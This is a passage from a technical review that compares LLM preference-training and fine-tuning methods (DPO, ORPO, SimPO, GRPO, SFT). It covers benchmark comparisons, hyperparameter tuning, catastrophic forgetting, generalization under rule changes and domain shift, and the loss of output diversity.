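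ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) also needs no reference model, and it combines SFT and preference training in one stage. Let $p(y)$ be the typical probability of a token in the answer, $\pi_\theta(y|x)^{1/|y|}$. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\rm ORPO}=-\log p(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)}-\log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\Big).$$

The first term trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, and the second compares the odds of the two answers. If $p$ is 0.8 for the preferred answer and 0.5 for the rejected one, their odds are 4 and 1, and the sigmoid gives 0.8.

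Several researchers have tried to fit these losses into one theory. In *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025) repeated the derivation of DPO, replacing the reference model with an arbitrary distribution they call the prior. Choosing the reference model as the prior gives DPO. Dividing the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the answer's length gives R-DPO, which discourages long answers. They get SimPO from a prior proportional to $\pi_\theta^{\,1-1/|y|}$ times a factor for the margin, because dividing $\pi_\theta$ by this power leaves $\pi_\theta^{1/|y|}$.

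But this prior contains the model being trained, so it changes with every update, whereas DPO's reference model stays fixed. The derivation shows that the losses have a common form. Unlike the equivalence proofs for diffusion and flow matching, it does not show that the losses have the same optimum, so only experiments can show whether the trained models differ.

### Eight losses, each tuned separately

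In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO with four other losses. They trained every model first with SFT and then on a fixed set of preference pairs. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each loss, usually with four learning rates. The project took 651 days of computing on a single A100 graphics processor.

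Two of the losses, ORPO and ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), had to change to fit this protocol. Both normally include the SFT term in the loss and have no $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved SFT into its own stage and multiplied the log-odds by a $\beta$. In a preliminary test on Llama 3.1 8B, training in two stages raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, while DPO reached 23.4%. The separate SFT stage thus made a far larger difference than the choice between ORPO and DPO. Tuning $\beta$ added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT in the main experiment with the same model. With a tenth of the SFT data, every loss still reached at least 95% of its full-data score.

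The first task was to summarize Reddit posts with Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-4o compared 500 summaries from each model with reference summaries. After SFT alone, the model won 35.6% of the comparisons. Seven of the eight losses raised this to between 90.2% and 92.6%, and the eighth, ASFT, raised it to 87.2%. With 500 comparisons, a win rate near 91% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the seven are practically tied. The task is also so easy that a better loss could not have raised the win rate much further.

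General instruction following was harder. The models were trained first on UltraChat, a collection of conversations, and then on the preference pairs of UltraFeedback. With the 3-billion-weight model, all eight losses produced length-controlled win rates between 10.3% and 11.4%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rates differed more. The table compares the Llama 3.1 8B results with those Meng and colleagues obtained using the same two data sets and the slightly older Llama 3 8B.

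| Loss | Llama 3 8B, 2024 study | Llama 3.1 8B, best setting | Llama 3.1 8B, mean of three best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.2 | 10.3 | |
| DPO | 18.2 | 26.8 | 26.2 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 27.7 | 27.0 |
| ORPO | 12.2 | 28.3 | 25.7 |
| APO-Zero | | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| NCA | | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| Cal-DPO | | 23.2 | 22.8 |
| ASFT | | 20.8 | 20.3 |

In the older study, the scores of the first four losses spanned almost 10 points, and ORPO was the worst of them. In the newer one, they are within 1.5 points, and ORPO is nominally the best. Each newer score has an uncertainty of about 0.8 points, so the order of these four means little. Averaging the three best settings puts ORPO last among them.

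SimPO's lead over DPO was 3.8 points in Meng and colleagues' study and 0.8 in the later one by Gorbatovski and colleagues. Tuning probably explains much of the difference. Meng and colleagues write that they tuned all methods thoroughly. They searched four learning rates for each method, but combined these with three values of $\beta$ for DPO and twelve combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO. The smallest $\beta$ they tried for DPO was 0.01, while Gorbatovski and colleagues found the best value to be 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 on Mistral 7B.

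### Comparing two answers or scoring each alone

The gap of about 5 points between the upper four losses and the lower four is too large to dismiss as noise. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute it to a difference in the formulas. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, because they use only the difference between the two answers' scores. The other four are pointwise, because they push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately. ASFT is the simplest example. If $r$ is the log-odds of an answer,

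$$\mathcal L_{\rm ASFT}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta r(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-\beta r(y_l)\big).$$

Suppose $\beta=1$, the preferred answer scores −1, and the rejected one scores −3. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference, 2, so it equals $-\log\sigma(2)=0.13$. If training raises both scores by 2, to 1 and −1, the pairwise loss stays the same. The pointwise loss drops from 1.36 to 0.63, although the model still ranks the two answers the same way.

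They used a permutation test to check whether the separation was due to luck. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four. If the difference between pairwise and pointwise losses had no effect, each division would be equally likely to have the largest gap between the group averages. In the 8-billion-weight experiment, the division into pairwise and pointwise losses had the largest gap, which gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest the test can produce with eight losses. The p-value was the same on all four measures, but these scored the same trained models, and two come from AlpacaEval 2, so they don't count as four independent confirmations.

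On Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise loss on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. Qwen 2.5 14B showed the same separation in its average score over six mathematics benchmarks, where a program rather than a judge model checks the answers. Uneven tuning can't explain the gap, because in the Llama 8B experiment each pointwise loss had at least 24 combinations of settings, while SimPO, a pairwise loss, had only seven.

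A permutation test can't rule out that the four pairwise losses are better because of something else they share. Comparing losses that differ only in being pairwise or pointwise gives better evidence. ORPO (pairwise) and ASFT (pointwise) both use the log-odds, and ORPO led by 7.4 points on Llama 3.1 8B. Gorbatovski and colleagues also took two other ways of scoring an answer from the literature and built a pairwise and a pointwise loss from each. The pairwise version did better every time, leading on Qwen 2.5 14B by 2.4 points with one score and 0.9 with the other. With the second score, however, even the pairwise version was 4.4 points worse than DPO. They conclude that the choice of score is secondary, which is true of the scores in the eight main losses but not of every possible score.

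They argue that a pointwise loss wastes some of the network's capacity. Some prompts have higher scores than others for all their answers, and a pointwise loss trains the model to remove these differences, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same prompt. The waste should affect results only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and can't do much with either kind of loss on very hard ones.

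Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this explanation on networks with one to eight hidden units, using 1,600 artificial pairs for training and another 400 for testing. When they added the same bonus to both answers for half of the prompts, pairwise losses ranked clearly more pairs correctly than the other losses at three hidden units, but the advantage disappeared above four. Without the bonus, all the losses did equally well. The results from real 8-billion-weight models also fit the explanation, since pairwise training left larger differences between prompts. But the researchers have no independent measure of difficulty. They describe instruction following as hard for the 3-billion-weight model and intermediate for the 8-billion-weight one after seeing where the gap appears, so the explanation did not predict these results.

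It does agree with Betker's thesis on one prediction, that the gap should vanish once models are large enough for the task. So far the gap has grown with model size. The average advantage of pairwise losses on AlpacaEval 2 was 0.5 points at 3 billion weights and 5.1 at 8 billion. On the mathematics benchmarks, it was 0.8 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and 1.5 for the 14B model. They tested no larger models.

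The "blur" in their title still fairly describes most of the field. Many well-known variants are pairwise, and none of the three they tested clearly outperformed tuned DPO. But a developer who switched from DPO to a pointwise loss would probably have got a worse model at the sizes where the gap appeared.

### About 240 runs with shared settings

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) covered more losses and model sizes with far less tuning. Its roughly 240 runs took about 235 hours on one H100 processor. Li trained the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on problems from GSM8K. The preference pairs came from the models' own solutions, while SFT used the solutions in the data set. All methods used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and the preference losses in the main comparison used $\beta=0.1$. The table shows the share of 1,319 test problems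 that the models answered correctly in the required format. SGRPO is a version of the online method GRPO.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO (online) | 32.5 | 58.0 | | |

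SimPO is the worst of these methods at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7 billion weights, while SFT goes from the best offline method at 1.5 billion to the worst at 7 billion. Li concludes that how methods rank on small models doesn't predict how they rank on large ones.

In a second experiment, Li trained the 1.5-billion-weight model with DPO and 19 variants, five times each. Because 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would be expected to produce about one false positive, Li divided the threshold by 19 (the Bonferroni correction). No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO. That difference was not significant after the correction, but five runs per loss are too few to rule it out. Li is therefore too confident in estimating that the choice of loss changes the score by about one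 point.

The differences almost disappeared on other tests. At 1.5 billion weights, the scores of SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and SGRPO differ by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder competition problems. Li describes how the ranking changes between the two tests, with SimPO rising from last to second. But a score of about 27% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of 0.6 points, more than the whole spread, so the differences are too small to rank the methods on MATH.

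The loss can still matter on hard problems. Li trained only on GSM8K, and training hardly changed the models on three tests of general reasoning either. Gorbatovski and colleagues used training data that covered a wider range of problems in their mathematics experiment, and the pattern was the opposite. For the 14-billion-weight model, seven of the eight losses scored between 85.9% and 87.6% on GSM8K. On MATH500, a smaller set of competition problems, the pairwise losses scored 54.2% to 55.0% and the pointwise losses 50.3% to 51.2%. Without SimPO, the GSM8K spread in Li's study also falls from 19.3 points to 8.9.

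### Online training in the same study

With 1.5 billion weights, SGRPO beat SFT by 3.6 points and DPO by 8.9, which agrees with the earlier evidence for training on a model's own answers. With 0.5 billion weights, it did slightly worse than DPO and took about 46 times as long. Li suggests that the smallest model produced too few correct solutions to learn from. A rough calculation supports this only partly, because it suggests that the smaller model had less to learn from than the larger one but still a good deal. SGRPO drew four answers per problem. If every problem were equally hard, the smaller model, which is right 19.6% of the time, would produce both right and wrong answers for 58% of problems, compared with 77% for the larger model, which is right 31.2% of the time.

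Two other online losses did much worse. GSPO, which computes its update for whole answers instead of single tokens, reached 39.6% at 1.5 billion weights, and CISPO reached 5.2%. Li treats CISPO as a failed run because its KL divergence stopped being a valid number. All three online losses used the same settings, so the low scores could come from the losses themselves or from settings that didn't suit them. Li ran no online training above 1.5 billion weights, so we don't know whether SGRPO would have kept its lead at the size where the offline ranking reversed.

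### Format failures, LoRA and repeated seeds

The fall in scores at 3 billion weights is mostly a failure of format. The untrained model gave the required format so rarely that it scored 10.7%. With a more flexible rule that accepts the number in other formats, it scored 62.9%. The two rules also rank the methods differently:

| Method | 3B, required format | 3B, flexible | 7B, required format | 7B, flexible |
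|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | |
| SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | | | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | | | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under the flexible rule, SFT, DPO and SimPO all lowered the 3-billion-weight model's score by 19 to 22 points. At 7 billion weights, DPO scored highest and SimPO second to last, less than a point above SFT. The complete reversal that Li reports therefore appears only under the stricter rule. Li acknowledges that format drives the change at 7 billion weights. SimPO's higher score under the stricter rule may mean the model often gave the right answer in the required format and then wrote another number.

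Li also trained the largest model, with 7 billion weights, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The smaller models were trained with full fine-tuning. To test whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li repeated three runs at 3 billion weights with LoRA and found almost no difference. But two of the LoRA scores, 18.04% for SFT and 6.90% for SimPO, are identical to those from full fine-tuning, which is surprising enough that the runs should be checked. A test at 3 billion weights, where most answers fail on format, is also weak evidence of what LoRA does at 7 billion.

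There was also a bug in the random seeds. A seed should change the order in which a run processes its examples. Li's framework never passed the seed to the component that shuffles the data, so offline runs with different seeds processed the same examples in the same order and almost always produced the same model. The online runs did vary, because the models sampled new answers. According to the appendix, the bug had different consequences in different parts of the study:

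- At 1.5 billion weights, Li fixed the bug and repeated SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO with three seeds each. The ranking stayed the same, but SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7% and DPO's from 51.2% to 49.1%.
- At 3 billion weights, Li lists one or two corrected runs per method. The corrected scores for seed 42 are identical to the original ones for both DPO and SimPO, although a new order of examples should have changed them.
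- At 0.5 and 7 billion weights, Li did not repeat the offline runs. The standard deviations of 0.0 for SFT, DPO and SimPO at 7 billion come from the bug and don't show that the results are stable. SimPO's lead over DPO there amounts to 26 of 1,319 problems.
- In the experiment with 20 losses, 12 had exactly the same final training loss for all five seeds. Five identical models should also have the same accuracy, yet the results list a spread of at least 0.6 points for every loss. The paper does not resolve this contradiction, so it's unclear how many independent runs lie behind the significance tests.

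The corrected runs at 1.5 billion parameters are the most reliable part of the study. They support the findings that SFT beat the preference losses on GSM8K at that size and that SimPO did badly with Li's settings.

### Why SimPO's results differ

Li says the variants ran with their published default settings. For SimPO, Li lists $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, but Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5, at least twenty times as large. The documentation of PyTorch, a common software library, also gives 2.0 as the default.

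A $\beta$ of 0.1 is normal for DPO, but the same value has a far weaker effect in SimPO. DPO multiplies $\beta$ by a sum over all tokens, while SimPO multiplies it by an average, and in a 150-token answer the sum is 150 times the average.

Li's settings are unusual in their ratio of $\gamma$ to $\beta$. To meet the margin, the preferred answer's average log-probability must exceed the rejected answer's by this ratio. Meng and colleagues used $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$ for Llama 3 8B, a ratio of 0.5, so tokens of the preferred answer must typically be 1.65 times as likely as those of the rejected answer. Li's ratio is 5, so they must typically be 148 times as likely. Because no probability exceeds 1, the typical token of the rejected answer would need a probability below 0.7%.

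With Li's values, the updates also hardly weaken as the model learns. Each update's strength is proportional to $\sigma(\gamma-\beta d)$, where $d$ is the difference between the two averages. When $d$ grows from 0 to 1, this factor falls from 0.73 to 0.27 with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, but only from 0.62 to 0.60 with Li's values. Training therefore keeps making rejected answers less likely even when they are already unlikely, with no reference model to limit the change. Rejected solutions to a math problem share many words and calculation steps with correct ones, so this probably makes correct solutions less likely too.

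The table compares SimPO with DPO in six experiments, using win rates for the chat models and accuracy on GSM8K for the others.

| Study | Model and test | SimPO's $\beta$ | $\gamma/\beta$ | SimPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, chat | 2.0 | 0.5 | +3.8 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.8 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 20 | 0.8 | −4.0 |
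| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 14B, GSM8K | 20 | 0.05 | −1.5 |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 0.1 | 5 | −10.4 |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.1 | 5 | +2.0 |

Poor settings probably don't fully explain SimPO's results, because even after tuning it did worse than DPO on GSM8K with both Qwen models. It may have a real disadvantage on mathematics. Meng and colleagues had already seen signs of this with the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, where SimPO lowered GSM8K accuracy from 40.5% to 35.3%, while DPO left it almost unchanged.

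The settings alone also don't explain why SimPO did well in Li's 7-billion-weight model, which used the same ones, but the best settings can change with model size. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO's best $\beta$ for instruction following was 0.01 at 3 billion weights and 0.003 at 8 billion. If the settings stay fixed as the model grows, each method may happen to be well tuned at a different size. The ranking can then reverse even if the methods would tie at every size after tuning. Li would have had to tune each method again for each model to show that the ranking itself depends on size.

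Li defends the fixed settings as realistic because many developers use defaults, and says the result is similar to that of Lucic and colleagues' study of GAN losses. But Lucic and colleagues tuned every loss on every data set, and much of their evidence came from the effects of that tuning. Fixed settings can show what a developer gets without tuning if they are each method's defaults.

Even the right default settings may not be enough for SimPO. *SimPER* (2025), which proposes a competing loss without such settings, reports that SimPO's results depend strongly on $\gamma$ and vary from model to model. In the mathematics experiments, SimPO did best with a $\beta$ of 20, about ten times the recommended value. That was the largest value Gorbatovski and colleagues tried, so a larger one might have worked better.

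## Equal scores, different models: diversity, forgetting and unfamiliar inputs

Two language models can score the same on the task they were trained for and still differ in how varied their answers are, which older abilities they keep and how they handle unfamiliar inputs. For example, the PPO and DPO models in Ivison and colleagues' comparison had close average scores but different strengths. The training method may cause such differences, but so may chance, because even models trained in exactly the same way can differ on inputs unlike their training data.

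### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. Arbitrary choices such as the random seed then decide which of these models a developer gets.

They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed, and tested all 50 models on ordinary and altered photographs.

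| Test photographs | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |

The models scored nearly the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores on pixelated ones varied more than ten times as much. A model's score on the ordinary test was almost no help in predicting its score on the altered pictures. A larger network, pretrained on another 300 million images, scored much higher on every test, but its accuracy on the contrast test still varied by 1.9 points between seeds.

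Language models showed the same effect. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, a model with 340 million weights, five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models agreed closely with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how strongly each model associated professions with women or men, and compared this with the share of women who work in each profession. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

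These models shared their data, architecture and training method, so the data did not determine everything about their behaviour. They are small by current standards, and Betker's thesis concerns large ones. But the results also make a gap between two methods on unfamiliar inputs hard to interpret without training each with several random seeds, because results can vary far more between runs there than on the ordinary test. Architecture can have a similar hidden effect, as with the U-Nets and transformers that drew the same pictures but filled in missing parts differently.

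### Why online training forgets less

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often damages its older abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets under SFT and under online training with GRPO. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on math, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Under GRPO, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. For SFT, DeepSeek R1 wrote the math solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers.

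To measure forgetting, they used six benchmarks unrelated to the new task, including tests of general knowledge, programming and following instructions. They trained dozens of models with different settings and looked for the best scores each method could keep on these benchmarks at a given accuracy on the new task. As that accuracy rose, the benchmark scores hardly changed with GRPO but fell with SFT, most sharply in mathematics. A model that controls a robot arm showed the same pattern.

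The proposed explanation is that a task usually has many solutions, and online training tends to find one close to the starting model. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The starting model answers A 40% of the time, B 10% and C 50%. In online training, the model writes its own answers and trains on only the correct ones. About 80% of those are A and 20% are B, so it learns to answer in those proportions. If another model wrote the SFT examples and always chose B, SFT teaches the model to answer B every time.

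| | A | B | C | Accuracy | KL divergence from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| Trained on its own correct answers | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 100% | 0.69 |
| Trained on outside answers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 2.30 |

Both trained models are always right, but the second has moved more than three times as far from the starting model. No model that is always right can be closer to it than the first. The divergence of any such model is at least $-\log p$, where $p$ is the starting model's chance of being right. Here $p$ is 0.5, so the minimum is 0.69.

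Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of this kind lead to the closest perfect solution the model can represent, under conditions that neural networks don't exactly satisfy. Real training also takes small steps instead of fitting the surviving answers exactly, which can favour A, the more common answer, by more than four to one.

One test of whether distance from the starting model affects forgetting used a small network that had learned to recognize both handwritten digits and clothing. Fine-tuning then taught it to tell even digits from odd ones, with any even digit counting as a correct answer for a picture of a 4. Across methods and settings, the KL divergence from the starting network, measured on digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the change in the weights explained at most 58%. For the language models, the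 divergence explained 71%.

In the digit experiment, the researchers also tried SFT on labels that were as close as possible to the starting network's own predictions while always being correct. This caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as that network had shown. The SFT loss therefore doesn't cause forgetting by itself.

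In the chemistry task, they compared four procedures to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of where the examples came from. GRPO uses the model's own answers, both right and wrong. A simpler online method uses only the model's correct answers, which makes it equivalent to SFT on examples the model keeps generating. The other two, ordinary SFT and a version of SimPO, learn from answers that come from outside the model, and SimPO also learns from wrong ones. The two online methods forgot similarly little, and SimPO behaved like SFT. Forgetting therefore depended on whether the answers came from the model itself, and also using wrong answers made little difference.

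*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes reduced forgetting to training on the model's own answers, rather than to a KL penalty or the way GRPO computes its advantages. Using only answers from the starting model was not enough, but SFT caused substantially less forgetting when the model wrote new answers for each pass through the data. The example with A and B can't explain this, because a single batch from the starting model already leads to the closest solution in that example. Real networks change gradually, and changing their answers to one question affects their answers to others, so fresh examples may help keep them moving toward the closest solution.

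The size of the gap depends on the learning rate. Shenfeld and colleagues tried no SFT learning rate below $10^{-5}$ on their language models. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), whose subtitle says that SFT forgets far less than one might think, cites earlier evidence that smaller rates preserve more general ability with comparable performance on the new task. It also notes that some studies of forgetting used one fixed recipe or chose the learning rate by performance on the new task alone. When that performance is comparable, it gives developers no reason to prefer a smaller rate.

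Forgetting remains common in practice. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT lowered scores for general abilities by 33.2 points on average. Larger models also seem to forget. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated SFT in chemistry on models with 7 and 14 billion weights, the models still lost much of their older ability in reaching high accuracy. They did not repeat GRPO at those sizes, so it's unclear whether the gap between the methods shrinks as models grow, as Betker's thesis implies.

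### New rules for a familiar game

Besides forgetting old skills, a model may fail to apply a new one when the rules change. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model had to make 24 from the numbers on four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model learned to steer by compass directions and then had to use left and right. The prompt always stated the current rule.

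Llama 3.2 Vision, a model with 11 billion weights, first received some SFT. Training then continued with either PPO or more SFT, using equal compute. The table shows the percentage of games solved, or of navigation steps chosen correctly, under the new rules.

| Task | Starting point | More SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
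| Navigation described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation with pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

PPO improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. But PPO's gains in the card game were small and depended on letting the model revise its answers after feedback from a checking program. PPO raised the text score by 5.99 points with up to ten attempts, but by only 0.48 with a single attempt. PPO also needed the initial SFT, since without it the model rambled and never earned a useful reward, and it couldn't fix a model that had already had too much SFT.

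In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue that the collapse under SFT happens because the rule in the training prompts never changed, so the model learned to ignore it. After SFT on bare answers, Llama 3.1 8B solved 71% of games under the trained rule and none when all face cards counted as 5. When the researchers stated a new rule in the prompt but marked the answers by the old one, the model solved 68%, which showed that it could still play the game but was no longer following the instructions.

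They then changed the SFT data in two ways, by varying the rules and by adding written reasoning to the answers.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Trained rule | Face cards = 5 | Face cards = 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT with varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT with reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
| SFT with both | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| GRPO after brief SFT | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

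SFT with both changes beat GRPO on everything except the game with five cards. This refutes the idea that imitation can only memorize, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning was unnecessary. Lin and colleagues first trained a Qwen model on the game with reinforcement learning, then used its correct answers, including the written reasoning, as the SFT examples.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, also looked at the amount of data. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on math problems and tested it on twelve tasks outside mathematics. GRPO raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem matched GRPO in mathematics but did worse on the other tasks. However, GRPO had trained on eight answers per problem, so SFT had much less to learn from.

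When the researchers used as many correct answers for SFT as GRPO had produced, about 39,000, most of the gap disappeared. Adding about 98,000 wrong answers, to match GRPO's total, made SFT perform as well as GRPO, perhaps because many wrong solutions contain correct steps. The best mixture, with 90% of its answers from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from Qwen3 14B, a stronger model, did better than GRPO. Using only Qwen3 14B's answers had worked less well in the experiments with one answer per problem.

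Some of the apparent failure to generalize may be a problem with answer format. After SFT on answers from Qwen3 14B alone, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The untrained model had scored 9.2%, and the model trained with GRPO scored 45.7%. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would give about 10%. The much lower score after SFT suggests that the model often failed to state its choice in the expected form.

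The original result therefore holds for a common setup, in which SFT gets one outside answer per problem and the prompts don't vary. The later experiments trace that result to the source, number and variety of the examples, because SFT could catch up without a change to its loss. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) makes a similar argument about models that process images, and proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap.

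### Preference training in a new domain

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares the preference-training losses DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. In one experiment, the models learned from human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and then summarized news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with one written by a person. The table shows Llama's win rates.

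| Training on Reddit data | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |

The gap was 25.7 points for ORPO and 38.0 for KTO without SFT beforehand. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods specialize too much in the original domain and that GRPO prevents this. But DPO, GRPO and PPO did about equally well on news. Their gaps differ because DPO did far better on Reddit, while PPO did worse there than the SFT model it started from. A developer who needed both kinds of summary would choose DPO. DPO would also be the choice for OLMo after SFT on both domains, where it had a larger gap than GRPO but won more often on news (66.9% vs. 55.9%).

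Relevant examples helped more than any change of loss. The researchers had a larger model write summaries of news articles, and treated these as preferred to the original ones. With these synthetic preferences, Llama's win rate on news was 78.5% with DPO, 80.2% with GRPO, 82.4% with ORPO and 83.0% with KTO. SFT on the larger model's summaries, with no preference training, reached 83.4%. The same model's summaries of Reddit posts helped much less, giving 44.2% on news with SFT and 62.9% with DPO, so the benefit came mostly from training on news.

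The procedure still mattered in two cases. In the first, SFT on news followed by SFT on Reddit gave a win rate of 56.4% on news, while the reverse order, with the same data and loss, gave 35.2%. In the second, 95.6% of OLMo's responses to requests involving violence were safe after SFT on safe answers from the larger model. Further training with DPO on the synthetic preferences lowered this to 63.1%, whereas KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%. All three losses are offline and used the same synthetic data, so the loss or its settings must be responsible. Llama stayed above 95% with DPO too, so DPO probably does not always have this effect.

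Models with equal win rates can also behave differently. Models trained on an engineering forum did about as well on cooking questions as on engineering ones. But when asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, one of these models mostly discussed dripping fat, smoke and the risk of fire. Models trained only on the engineering forum lost 3 to 4 points when the researchers told the judge to penalize answers in the wrong style of expertise.

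### Diversity after preference training

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), an early study of diversity, compared SFT and PPO on LLaMA 7B. The PPO model wrote better summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. But when the researchers drew 16 summaries of the same post from each model, the PPO model's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike.

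The preference objective itself explains some of this narrowing, because its best model multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ sets the penalty for leaving the reference model. Suppose three answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, their probabilities become 88%, 12% and less than 1%, even though all three may be good answers. With $\beta=1$, the probabilities would be 41%, 34% and 25%, so a stronger penalty should preserve variety. But Kirk and colleagues found that raising the penalty lowered both quality and diversity, so something in the training process must also have contributed to the narrowing.

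DPO shares this ideal solution, so it should narrow a model's answers too. Karouzos and colleagues confirmed this for summaries. They measured diversity by converting 16 summaries of each text into vectors and subtracting their average cosine similarity from 1. Diversity was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit data, 0.32 with ORPO and 0.24 with DPO. A model can therefore lose diversity without online training, and learning from preferences is the likelier cause.

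With the synthetic news summaries, the source of the examples probably mattered more. Diversity fell to between 0.07 and 0.08 with the offline preference losses, but only to 0.22 with PPO and 0.25 with GRPO. GRPO and DPO had similar win rates on news, but GRPO's summaries were about three times as diverse. All of these models started with SFT on the larger model's summaries. In the preference stage, the offline methods trained on those summaries again, while GRPO and PPO used them only for the reward model and updated the language model on its own summaries. Karouzos and colleagues also credit the KL penalty for the diversity that PPO and GRPO kept, but DPO's loss includes a form of that penalty and DPO still lost nearly all its diversity.

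The offline models had picked up a stock pattern from the larger model, in which a summary opens with "The article discusses" and goes on to what the author argues and recommends. About 10% of their summaries followed this pattern, compared with 10.5% of the larger model's and only about 0.2% of the human ones. Each of these summaries reads well by itself, so a judge that sees one at a time can't detect the repetition.

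## How researchers test whether a method matters

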